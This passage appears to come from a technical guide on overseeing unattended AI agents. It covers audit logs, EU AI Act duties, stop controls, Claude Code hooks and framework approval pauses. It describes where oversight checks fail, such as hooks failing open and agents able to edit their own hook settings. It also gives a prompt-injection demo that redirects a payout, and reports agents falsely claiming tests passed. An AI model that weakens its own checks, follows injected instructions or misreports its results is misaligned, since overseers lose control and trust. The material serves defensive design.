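To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Auditors of much smaller systems can do the same, for example by picking 20 orders from the supplier's records and looking for each one in the agent's log. If an order is missing from the log, either the log is incomplete or something else placed the order.

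An auditor doing a smaller investigation can also skip most of the log if the records link inputs to outputs. The mailbox agent's auditor can follow those links back from the deletion and read only a handful of records, even if the week's log contains thousands.

### Privacy and retention

A log that shows why an agent deleted an email may contain the email itself, along with passwords and other people's personal details. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and putting only hashes (fingerprints of the text) in the main log. An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short item such as a phone number, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret in the calculation.

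Keeping the text separate also makes it easier to erase. If a company has to delete a customer's message, it can remove the stored text and leave the fingerprint in the log. The hash chain still works, although an auditor can no longer read the message.

Choosing how long to keep the text is harder. If an agent saves a note in March and acts on it in November, the auditor will need the conversation from March. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping any part of a session that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists. A company that wants to delete conversations sooner should also delete the memories that came from them.

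### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that tidies a mailbox or buys bearings normally wouldn't.

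Four articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, matter most here:

| Article | Who it applies to | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates |
| 14 | The system's provider | People must be able to understand and monitor the system, override its output and stop it safely |
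| 19 | The system's provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Give oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system, and normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require a person to watch every step, so an unattended run may be lawful if people can monitor and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is a danger for someone who approves requests all day.

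The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (8 July 2026) amended the Act, postponing the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

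Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Technical standards may eventually supply more detail, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until there is one for logging, providers have to decide whether to record things like approvals and dropped constraints.

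Companies should treat six months as the minimum time to keep logs. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the January records by then.

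## What oversight do ready-made agents offer?

Someone who builds a harness chooses where to put the approval gates, how a stop works and who keeps the log. Most people instead use a finished product, whose maker has already made those choices. Users can change some settings, but an agent they leave running overnight will often use the defaults.

### Stop controls and monitoring in 30 products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of ready-made agents. It covers 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code and Codex but not OpenClaw, as they were on 31 December 2025 (AI Agent Index, *Further Details*). The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, such as whether the user can stop it. They relied on public information and didn't test whether any of the controls worked.

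Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found none for Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, although all four can work autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Someone who has to shut down ten working agents to stop a faulty one is likely to hesitate. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users little chance to step in once a task had started.

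Like Google's Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx and n8n were also among six platforms whose agents can start in response to an event, such as a new email, and then work without human involvement. An agent that starts by itself and has no known stop control is a poor choice for unattended work. But a control can exist without being documented, so a buyer should ask the maker about it and then test it.

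Monitoring varied just as much. Ten products showed a detailed record of the agent's actions along with its reasoning, and another six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or notified users only when they reached a usage limit, so an owner might not learn that an agent had been repeating itself all night until it ran out of quota.

Seven makers publish the code of their framework or harness, including OpenAI for Codex and Google for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. A security team can read that code to find out what a stop request does.

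Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight of the index's safety categories. Outsiders can therefore examine its defaults in unusual detail, though this doesn't prove it is the safest.

### Three ways to leave Claude running

A user can run Claude Code on their own machine and follow it from a phone through Remote Control. They can also schedule a prompt for Claude Code to run in the cloud. Developers who want Anthropic to run the harness and keep the session log on its servers can use Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* lists scheduled runs, limited permissions and a trace of every tool call among the product's features.

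| Question | Claude Code on the user's machine | Claude Code scheduled task | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the documentation | 22 September to 24 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 10 June and 26 November 2026 |
| Where is the session? | On the machine, with a transcript on Anthropic's servers while Remote Control is connected | In the user's online account | On Anthropic's servers |
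| Can it start on a schedule? | Yes, through the desktop app or the user's own scheduler | Yes, up to once an hour, or after a GitHub event or a request from another program | Yes |
| What can block an action? | Permission rules, auto mode's classifier and hooks | The same, except for hooks in the personal settings on the user's machine | Permission policies and limits on credentials |
| Can a person step in from another device? | Yes, while the machine and the process are running | Yes, by opening the run online; a switch pauses the schedule | Developers can follow sessions in a web console |
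| Does a pending approval survive a restart? | Yes, if a hook has deferred the call; an ordinary prompt needs a running process | The prompt waits until someone answers | The session's history survives, so the work can resume |
| What can the user restore? | The conversation and most direct file edits, but not the effects of shell commands | Code, by rejecting the run's branch, but not messages the agent has sent | The workspace, from a checkpoint saved when the session goes idle |
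| Could the agent alter the log? | Possibly, because the transcript is a file on the same machine | The user reads the transcript online, away from the agent's workspace | The log is append-only and outside the agent's process |
| What happens when nobody is there? | If a session can't show a prompt, Claude Code refuses the call unless a hook allows it | Auto mode decides most cases, and the run waits if it needs a person | The developer's policy applies |

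### Waiting for an absent user

Anthropic has changed how its scheduled tasks get human approval. In April 2026, when Anthropic still called these tasks routines, they ran without approval prompts. By 12 November, runs started in auto mode and stopped to ask for approval when an action matched a rule that required it, or when the classifier had blocked too many actions. The prompt waited until someone opened the run and answered it.

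A scheduled task therefore pauses after repeated blocks, whereas other runs without a screen end. But each task belongs to one person's account, and that person can't share it with teammates. A company that wants a deputy to answer when the owner is on holiday will probably need a different arrangement.

A user also can't approve actions in advance by writing "I approve all deletions" in the saved prompt. Anthropic treats that prompt as the assignment, but not as consent for particular actions during a run. That seems right, because a person writing the prompt can't know what the agent will try to delete months later. If another program starts the task and sends extra text, Claude receives that text labeled as untrusted and should follow instructions in it only if the saved prompt allows it.

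By default, a new task can read and write through every connector in the user's account, including links to services such as Slack and Google Drive. A task that only needs to label software issues could also post messages to colleagues unless the user removes the connectors it doesn't need. The default network setting is stricter and limits runs to a list of common development sites.

The agent's commits and messages also appear under the user's name, which makes an audit harder. Claude normally puts its code changes on a branch whose name starts with `claude/`, but a Slack message may not show that the agent wrote it. The agent also has the user's privileges, so if a GitHub rule protects the main branch but lets this user bypass it, the agent can bypass it too.

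For work on the user's own machine, Anthropic now makes auto mode the default in the terminal. Unless the user changes the settings, the classifier treats only the agent's working folder and the online copies linked to that project as trusted. In a stricter mode called `dontAsk`, Claude Code generally denies any call that would otherwise go to a person, according to Anthropic. This mode suits a nightly job whose needs the user knows in advance, because unexpected requests fail. On a less predictable job, the agent may get very little done.

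### "Succeeded" may not mean finished

A scheduled task's history labels each run as succeeded, failed or cancelled, based on how the session ended. A run can therefore count as a success even if the network blocked its requests, a tool was missing or Claude couldn't finish the job. The transcript has the details, but the owner of a nightly task may not open it for weeks.

Some runs never start. If the task's connection to GitHub expires, Claude Code skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. It also drops GitHub events above an hourly limit, and rejects runs once the user reaches their subscription limit, unless the user has turned on paid extra usage.

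A user can ask Claude why last night's run did nothing, and it will read the log and explain. But the user has to notice the problem first, so a separate monitor should raise an alert if an expected result, such as a list of labelled issues, doesn't arrive.

### Approving and stopping from a phone

With Anthropic's Remote Control, the agent keeps working on the user's computer and the phone acts as a second screen. As of 24 November, the user can approve actions, send new instructions and stop background tasks from the phone. The phone can also show a notification when Claude needs a decision, if the user has turned that on.

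Permission prompts and Claude's own questions stay open until someone answers. Some other dialogs close after five minutes, and Claude Code continues with the no-action choice. The computer must stay on and the Claude Code process must keep running. In the mode that serves several sessions at once, the process exits after about ten minutes without a network connection, so an overnight router fault could take the agent offline until morning.

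If the phone loses contact, the user sees a message such as "Remote Control disconnected", which doesn't show whether Claude has stopped or is still working on the computer. A user who must be sure that an agent has stopped therefore needs another way to reach the machine, or a way to revoke the agent's credentials.

A phone that can approve an agent's actions is a target for theft. Anthropic offers an optional setting that accepts only registered devices and requires a sign-in within the last 18 hours, which a fingerprint or face scan can renew. The setting is off by default, but it is worth turning on for anyone who gives an agent access to live systems.

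GitHub has a similar feature for the command-line version of Copilot, its coding assistant. The user can approve requests and answer questions from a phone, but again the machine must be online. If an organisation provides the account, one of the organisation's owners must first enable remote viewing and control.

### What rewinding misses

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each message from the user. According to Anthropic's documentation of 22 September, it keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints and deletes them after about 30 days. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

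This works well when the user sends a message every few minutes. But an overnight run may have only one message, at the start. Its only checkpoint then dates from before the work began, and restoring it to undo one mistake would also discard eight hours of good work.

Rewinding also restores only the files that Claude changed with its editing tools. If Claude deletes a file with a shell command, rewinding can't bring it back. It also can't undo most edits by sub-agents, or changes made by other sessions unless they touched the same files.

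Anthropic recommends using Git as well. If the agent commits its work after each task, an overnight run leaves the user with several restore points. Neither method can restore a deleted database, so the user needs separate database backups.

### Where the evidence goes

Claude Code keeps its transcripts on the user's disk and deletes them after 30 days by default. EU law will require six months for high-risk systems, and a careful user might keep transcripts longer than 30 days even for ordinary work.

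To keep a copy out of the agent's reach, the user can add a hook that sends every tool call to a separate server, and hooks that run after each call to send its result or error.

Managed Agents keeps its log outside the process that runs the agent. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a console in which a developer can move along a timeline and open any event to see its raw data. The service also keeps passwords and access tokens in a separate vault, so the code that Claude writes can't read them from its workspace. The log remains until someone deletes the session, so a company should limit who can delete sessions or keep its own copy of the log.

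Managed Agents has a scheduled process called Dreaming, which reads past sessions, looks for patterns and revises the agent's memories. This could help an agent avoid repeating a mistake, but the revisions happen while nobody is watching, and later sessions rely on them. Memory systems often record a claim with more authority than its source had, so anyone who uses Dreaming should be able to see which sessions led to each memory.

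### A hook that stops a deletion

Claude Code's hooks let a user add checks without building a harness. One of the examples in Anthropic's hook reference, as of 7 November, blocks a command that deletes a folder:

1. Claude asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which would delete the folder and everything in it.
2. Before running the command, Claude Code triggers an event called `PreToolUse`. The user has set the hook to run only for shell commands that match `rm *`, so a command such as `npm test` wouldn't start it.
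3. Claude Code starts the user's script and sends it a structured description of the call, including the tool's name, the full command and an identifier. If a sub-agent made the request, the description identifies the sub-agent too.
4. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints the decision `deny` with a reason.
5. Claude Code blocks the command and passes the reason to Claude, which can then try something else.

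If the script finds nothing wrong, it prints nothing, and the command goes through the usual permission checks. A hook can also change the command before it runs or make Claude Code prompt the user. If several hooks return different decisions, a refusal overrides the rest.

This hook illustrates the method but wouldn't protect much, because an agent can delete things in many other ways, as the PocketOS case showed. The hook covers only Bash. On Windows, Claude may use PowerShell instead, and then the hook never runs. Anthropic describes the filter in step 2 as best-effort and recommends permission rules for firm limits.

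### When the hook itself fails

When a hook script finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. Claude Code blocks the tool call if the code is 2. By convention, programs return 1 when they fail, but Claude Code treats a 1 as an error in the hook and normally lets the call go ahead. A deletion the script was meant to check will therefore usually proceed if the script crashes, the user mistypes its location, or it exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes for most hooks. Claude Code puts an error notice in the transcript, but in an unattended run nobody is there to read it.

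From version 2.1.295 on, users can change this by adding `onFailure: "block"` to a hook that runs a script or calls a web service. Anyone who relies on a hook to enforce a limit should use this setting. Users can test it by temporarily pointing the hook at a script that doesn't exist and asking Claude to list the files in a folder. Claude Code should refuse even that harmless command.

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code's harness, has the opposite default for hooks written as functions. If one of these hooks times out before a tool call, the call doesn't run. A team that moves a check from one system to the other should retest what happens when the check fails.

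Whether a hook runs, and whether an agent can change it, also depends on where it is stored. A cloud session doesn't read the personal settings on the user's laptop, so a hook that works there may be missing from a scheduled cloud task. Claude Code normally applies changes to its settings files straight away, so an agent that can edit those files could weaken its own hook. An organisation can put hooks in centrally managed settings, and project or user settings can't turn those hooks off.

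### Holding a call for days

A hook can also return `defer`, which provides an approval gate that survives a restart. The run ends, and Claude Code keeps the pending call in the saved session. Another program can then ask a person to approve the call through whatever interface the company uses. Once the person decides, the program resumes the session and the hook runs again, this time allowing or refusing the call.

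The request has no deadline, although Claude Code deletes the saved session after 30 days by default. The company has to add its own reminders and expiry date, and the hook should check that the request is still valid before allowing the call.

Deferring works only when Claude Code runs without its interactive screen and Claude requests a single tool call in that turn. If Claude requests more than one, Claude Code ignores the deferral and sends the call through the normal permission process, where auto mode might approve it. A company that requires a person's decision should therefore back up the hook with a permission rule or a second check, and include a turn with several calls in its tests.

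### Hooks for forgetting and finishing early

Claude Code's `SessionStart` hook can restore instructions lost during a long run. It runs a script when a session begins or resumes, and again after compaction, and adds whatever the script prints to Claude's context. The script could repeat "ask before deleting" each time a summary might have dropped it. Anthropic advises writing such text as a fact, for example "The user approves every deletion personally", because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against hijacking. Like a pinned constraint, the reminder doesn't enforce the limit.

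The `Stop` hook runs when Claude is about to finish. If its script exits with code 2, Claude has to keep working. A user could have the script run the project's tests and exit with code 2 if they fail, so that the agent can't end the job just by saying it is done. But the failure setting has no effect on this hook, so if the script is missing, Claude can finish without the check. The run also needs a limit on time or money, in case the tests can never pass.

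### Five months with eight repositories

A developer's personal project shows how some of these features work together. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a Mac mini with no screen attached that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight software projects. This is one person's account of his own system, and he reports no comparison with another way of working.

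Each time it starts, a coordinating agent looks for work in a fixed order, beginning with projects whose main version is failing its automatic checks and ending with ideas for improvements. It gives each task to a worker agent with a fresh copy of the code. The worker runs the project's checks, then sends its changes to a separate Claude process for review. The reviewer sees only the changes, without the worker's reasoning. The worker keeps fixing problems until the reviewer replies "No issues found".

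Nothing becomes part of a project until Holloran merges it. The agents use their own GitHub account, which can propose changes but can't approve or merge them. GitHub enforces that limit, so it doesn't depend on the agents remembering it. The separate account also shows which changes came from an agent, which isn't clear when a scheduled task acts under its owner's name.

Holloran tries to save his attention for decisions that need it. He receives a review request only after every automatic check has passed. If an agent needs a decision from him, it writes a numbered question in a file so that later runs can refer to it. Each proposal lists the checks that ran, the number of review rounds and any findings the worker chose not to fix. Holloran reads the skipped findings first, which is sensible because those are the points on which the worker overruled its reviewer.

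In one November run, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 within a few hours. If that took four hours, he spent about seven minutes on each on average, which may be plenty for routine updates but would be very little for a new feature. He doesn't report how many merged changes later turned out to be faulty, so the merge count is weak evidence of their quality.

He has so far described the failures only briefly, mostly as subjects for later posts. Workers reported that tests had passed when the official checks had failed. Logins failed silently, and some runs ended with a success code. Agents working at the same time interfered with one another. After he made some projects private, the automatic checks used up a month's allowance in 11 days.

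The coordinating agent also keeps notes on what it has learned, and had 98 after five months. Some of these notes correct mistakes in earlier ones. Two of the rules it had learned, about when to treat a failed check as random noise, turned out to be false. A mistake in a note can affect every later run, so the notes need review as much as the code does.

The most serious problems on his list concern security. Strangers could write pull request comments that his agents would then read, and access tokens leaked into the transcripts. His approval gate protects the main version of each project, but it can't undo a leak that happens before he reviews anything, so the agents also need credentials that can do little harm if someone else obtains them.

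## What do frameworks and durable-execution services give developers?

Some companies need an agent that follows their own approval rules and keeps records in their own systems, so their developers build a harness, usually on top of an agent framework or a durable-execution service. An agent framework supplies the agent loop, connects the model to tools and usually offers a way to pause. A durable-execution service runs any program, whether or not it includes an agent, and uses replay to continue after a crash. With either one, developers still have to write several controls themselves.

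### How frameworks pause a run

In LangGraph, a developer builds an agent as a graph of steps called nodes, which might call the model or run a tool. Deep Agents, also from LangChain, is a ready-made harness built on LangGraph. A node pauses a run by calling `interrupt()`. According to LangChain, LangGraph then saves the state, passes the node's question to the program that started the run and waits indefinitely. That program has to collect the answer and resume the run, using the thread ID under which LangGraph saved the state.

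Whether the pause survives a restart depends on the storage the developer chose. LangGraph can keep checkpoints in the computer's memory, which is convenient for a demonstration, but LangChain warns that a restart erases them. Checkpoints saved in a database survive. According to LangChain's *Durability*, the developer can also choose whether LangGraph saves before the next step starts, while the next step runs, or only when the graph exits. With the last option, a crash nine hours into an overnight run can lose all nine hours of work.

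When a paused LangChain run resumes, the whole node containing the pause runs again from its first line, according to the company's detailed guide to interrupts. LangChain's *Core capabilities overview*, however, describes the run as picking up "exactly where it stopped." If the node emailed the manager before pausing, the manager's approval triggers a second email. LangChain therefore tells developers to put actions that affect outside systems after the pause or in a separate node, and to check prices and stock again after a long wait.

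In Deep Agents, the developer lists the tools that need approval, and all other tools run freely. A reviewer can approve a call, edit it, reject it or respond in the tool's place. Responding is meant for questions to the user. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model may take the message as a sign that the tool succeeded. A large edit can also lead the model to reconsider its plan and call the tool again. If several calls need approval at once, the decisions must come back in the same order as the requests. If a review screen sorts payments by size and the code doesn't restore the original order, a refusal could apply to the wrong payment.

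Once a developer adds the approval handler in Strands, a toolkit from Amazon's cloud division, every tool call waits for a person unless the tool is on an allowed list. If a colleague later adds a tool for issuing refunds, Strands will hold its calls for approval, while Deep Agents will run them until someone adds the tool to the approval list. Strands is safer in this respect, but its standard handler lets the reviewer only approve or deny. Strands Agents also describes an optional trust mode, in which a reviewer can approve a tool for the rest of the session, so someone who trusts a payment tool after a $20 request won't be asked about a later request for $20,000.

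According to Rao (2026), in *How Agent Frameworks Solve Human-in-the-Loop*, developers using the OpenAI Agents SDK can mark a tool as needing approval, and the run pauses when the model calls it. The developer's program can then convert the paused run to text, store it and restore it later.

| Question | LangGraph with Deep Agents | OpenAI Agents SDK | Strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it save? | The state after each round of steps, plus any smaller tasks the developer marks | The state of the paused run | The session's state |
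| Does a paused run survive a restart? | Yes, with a database | Yes, if the developer stores it | Yes, with a session manager |
| Can a reviewer edit the action? | Yes | No | Only if the developer writes a custom pause |
| How long can it wait? | Indefinitely | As long as the developer keeps the saved run | As long as the saved session exists |
| Who resumes it? | The developer's program | The developer's program | The developer's program |
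| What history remains? | Checkpoints, until someone deletes them | Whatever the developer stores | Whatever the session manager stores |

Rao concludes that Deep Agents is the only one of six frameworks to offer both editing and a pause that survives a restart. But Rao rates the OpenAI SDK as partly resumable and Pydantic AI as not resumable, although developers can save and restore what a run needs in both. Rao's sample code for Deep Agents also omits the checkpoint storage that LangChain requires for resuming.

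Microsoft's AutoGen treats the person as another participant in a conversation between agents. Rao notes that the conversation never truly pauses, so it loses its state if the process exits. These limits may not apply to AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. Van Dongen reports that Google's Agent Development Kit saves events as the agent works, and groups it with the frameworks that restart from a saved boundary.

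### How durable-execution services wait

Temporal runs the developer's program as a workflow and records the result of each outside step. A person's answer arrives as a signal, a message that Temporal delivers to the waiting workflow. *LangGraph in production* (Ruhe, Hyde and Strauch, 2026), written for Temporal, says the answer can arrive an hour or a month later, with no process kept open in the meantime. Restate, a competitor, records every model call and tool result in a similar way. It acknowledges that Temporal provides recovery, retries, timers and signals, so the two have much in common.

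Cloudflare offers three kinds of pause. A connected tool server can ask the user a question and typically waits minutes for the answer. A workflow can wait months or years for approval. The third kind is for agents that write a short program to call several tools. When the program reaches a tool that needs approval, Cloudflare records the call and its arguments and stops the program. After approval, Cloudflare replays the program and carries out the approved call.

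| Question | Temporal | Restate | Cloudflare Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it save? | The result of each outside step | The result of each recorded step, such as a model call | The result of each workflow step |
| Does a paused run survive a restart? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a reviewer edit the action? | If the developer's code accepts an edited version | If the developer's code accepts an edited version | If the developer's code accepts an edited version |
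| How long can it wait? | A month or longer | Six weeks or longer | Months or years |
| Who resumes it? | The developer's program sends the answer, and the service continues the run | The same | The same |
| What history remains? | A record of every step, which a very long run can split into parts | A log of every step | Step results, plus any table of decisions the developer creates |

### A payment that needs approval

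Suppose the 500 bearings have arrived and the agent asks to pay the supplier's invoice for $2,050. The first version below uses a saved checkpoint, as in LangGraph. Each comment marks something the developer has to write.

```
step prepare:
    save request (payee and amount)
    save key = "pay-" + invoice number             # duplicate protection
    save deadline = now + 2 days                   # expiry

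step ask:
    answer = pause(request)

step pay:
    if answer is not "approve": end
    if now is past deadline: end                   # expiry
    if approver may not approve request: end       # authorisation
    bank.pay(request, key)                         # duplicate protection

separate program:
    when a run pauses: notify the manager          # notification
    when the manager answers:
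        check the manager's login                  # authorisation
        resume(thread ID, answer)
    every hour: end requests past their deadline   # expiry
```

The second version uses a durable workflow:

```
workflow pay_invoice(request):
    key = "pay-" + invoice number                  # duplicate protection
    step: notify the manager                       # notification
    answer = wait_for_approval(limit = 2 days)
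    if there is no answer: end                     # expiry
    if answer is not "approve": end
    step: end if approver may not approve request  # authorisation
    step: bank.pay(request, key)                   # duplicate protection

separate program:
    when the manager answers:
        check the manager's login                  # authorisation
        send(workflow ID, answer)
```

With the workflow, the developer doesn't have to write the hourly search for expired requests, because the service keeps the timer. The service also restarts the run if the process crashes during the payment. In the first version, the developer would need another program to detect the crash.

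Developers need to guard against duplicate actions whether they use a framework such as LangGraph or a durable-execution service such as Temporal. LangChain acknowledges that LangGraph may run a node more than once, and Temporal retries failed steps.

The key must exist before the payment step starts. Cloudflare's sample for expense claims creates a random expense ID inside the step that processes the claim, so a developer who used that ID as the bank's key could pay twice after a crash. A key based on the invoice number stays the same after any crash, and also if the model asks to pay that invoice again.

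Developers need to test what happens when an approval request expires, even when the service provides the timer. One of Cloudflare's samples treats an empty answer as an expired request, but the basic sample continues to processing without checking the answer. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, the basic sample would process an expense that nobody had approved. A developer can check this by setting the time limit to one minute and leaving the request unanswered.

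Notification code is easy to write, but developers can easily put it in the wrong place. In the checkpoint version, a message sent from the "ask" step just before the pause would go out again when the manager answers, because that step restarts. The message should show the saved request. Cloudflare's sample list of pending approvals sets every amount to 0, with a comment that the real figure should come from the workflow. If the developer overlooks that comment, the manager sees a request headed "$0".

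Authorisation needs the most thought, because the function that resumes a run usually accepts an answer from any program that can call it. LangGraph can check that an answer has the right format, such as a yes-or-no field and a note, but this check doesn't establish who gave it. Cloudflare's sample screen always sends "admin" as the approver's name. Another Cloudflare sample requires several approvers but counts whatever user names the calling program supplies, so one person could approve twice under different names. The server should take the approver's identity from a verified login.

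The record of the decision needs similar protection. Cloudflare's sample audit table is an ordinary table in the agent's own database. Cloudflare calls it immutable, but nothing in the sample prevents later code from changing a row. The developer should also send each decision to a log that the agent can't edit.

### Are checkpoints enough?

Writing for Restate, Van Dongen argues that checkpoints alone don't give an unattended run a way to be restarted, protection against two copies running at once, or timers that survive a crash. Ruhe and colleagues make a similar case for Temporal, writing that a LangGraph run exists in a single process and ends when that process does. Both companies sell durable-execution services, and both posts rely on argument and examples, with no test results.

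LangChain addresses this with Agent Server, a separate product that runs LangGraph programs. According to LangChain, worker processes claim runs from a queue before starting them, and the queue allows only one run per thread at a time. *The runtime behind production deep agents* (Runkle and Trivedy, 2026), which LangChain published three months before Temporal's post, explains that if a worker crashes, the server releases its claim and another worker continues from the latest checkpoint. Temporal's description therefore fits the LangGraph library on its own, but not LangGraph on Agent Server.

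Automatic restart still has limits. According to an answer in the LangChain forum thread *Long-running run getting cancelled by aggressive workers scale down*, when a server shuts down a worker to save resources, the worker gets a limited time to finish, three minutes in that case, and the server then puts the run back in the queue. By default, it does this up to three times per run. A run that lasts several days on a frequently updated system could use up all three, so its developer should raise the limit and set an alert for runs that reach it. A company that installs Agent Server itself gets a single-machine setup by default, so no other worker can take over if that machine fails.

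The queue largely prevents two copies of the same agent run from working at once. Restate also rejects log entries from a worker it has replaced. LangChain's guide describes how a worker claims a run, but it doesn't describe a similar check on late writes from a replaced worker.

Timers remain a weak point for LangGraph. It can limit how long a step may run, but the limit resets with each new attempt, and an approval pause has no deadline. A developer can use a scheduled job in Agent Server to look for expired requests, as in the first payment example, but has to write and test that job.

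Van Dongen's objection about new code also still applies. LangChain's overview states that runs survive code revisions, but a run that survives can still misread old data, as the run in van Dongen's fraud example did with an old score. Restate's version pinning avoids this problem.

LangGraph developers can partly avoid repeating work within a step by wrapping each email or database change in its own task, which lets a resumed run skip the tasks it has finished. But LangGraph repeated a saved task in Khan's crash tests, so developers should check that this works with their own settings.

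Developers can also combine a framework with a durable-execution service. In July 2026, Temporal released a preview of a plugin that runs a LangGraph program as a Temporal workflow. Temporal's sample keeps LangGraph's checkpoints only in memory, since Temporal stores the progress. The developer has to decide where each part runs. According to Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, any node that runs inside the workflow must behave identically every time. Temporal's *Deep Agents integration* adds that an agent's tools run inside the workflow by default, so the developer must move any tool that contacts an outside service out of it.

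The LangGraph library and a database are probably enough for an agent that reads files for ten minutes and writes a summary, because someone can rerun it if it fails. An agent that waits weeks and pays suppliers needs something outside its own process to restart it, and either Agent Server or a durable-execution service can do that. Durable-execution services are better when the run depends on deadlines or may outlast several software releases.

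### Stop messages and reruns

By default, Agent Server holds a message sent during a run until the run has finished. If a user types "stop", the agent will therefore complete the work they wanted to prevent before it receives the message. Developers can instead make a new message halt the run, with or without keeping its progress, but a stop button that cancels the run directly is safer.

A developer using only the LangGraph library can call `request_drain()`, which makes LangGraph finish the current round of steps, save a checkpoint and stop. This works well for pausing an agent before maintenance, but it doesn't interrupt a step that is already running.

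LangGraph's checkpoints also let an investigator return to an earlier point, change the state and run the agent again from there without altering the original history. The investigator could test whether an agent would still have deleted the emails if the summary had kept the user's instruction. But Runkle and Trivedy explain that the new run makes real model and tool calls. Investigating a mistaken payment this way could send it again, so the rerun should use test accounts.

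### What happens if the developer adds nothing?

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another agent framework) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to payment functions. It examines whether the code checks the values in a tool call, such as the payee and amount, before the tool runs.

None of the three did this by default. Each controls which tools the agent can use, and the two frameworks can also check that a call has the right form, but a thief's account number would pass that check. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and relies on a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies. The audit didn't cover the software on Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

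To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output calling a tool to change a simulated merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's ordinary code ran the tool, and the account changed. This is an example of a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. An attacker could plant the instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads.

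Mellafe Zuvic then put a checking program called ScopeGate between the model and the tools. It applies four tests:

1. The tool must be on the developer's list.
2. Restricted values, such as the payee, must match approved ones.
3. The amount must lie between zero and a set limit.
4. An action that needs duplicate protection must have a key.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a test or causes an error. The developer sets the approved values in a configuration that the model can't change. ScopeGate blocked the payout because the attacker's account wasn't on the approved list.

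It also blocked all 48 calls designed to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that could adjust after being told why each call was refused. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the person who built the program, so they don't show how it would do against other attackers.

An early version had a serious fault. It refused amounts above the limit but accepted the special value "not a number", because a "greater than" comparison with that value is always false. Checking that the amount was within the permitted range fixed this. Even a four-line payment check therefore needs tests with unusual inputs.

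The model affects how often such a check matters. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion tests, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60% of trials, and 15 top models in 19%. Individual results ranged from 0% to 100%, and all the models date from June 2026 or earlier. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day has good reason to pick a cheap model, so it may need the check more.

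The audit doesn't report a bug in the three products. A general framework can't come with a list of the suppliers a particular company pays, so the developer has to provide it. But a framework could block a payment tool from running until the developer has done so.

Developers can already add checks to an agent's tool calls. In Deep Agents, they can write a short function that examines each call and pauses only some of them, such as payments above $500 or to a new payee. LangChain also lets developers wrap every tool call in their own code, which can refuse the call. But if a developer connects a payment tool to LangGraph and adds nothing else, the agent will pay any account the model specifies, for any amount the payment service accepts. It won't pause or notify anyone, and if the process crashes, it will leave no checkpoint showing how far it got.
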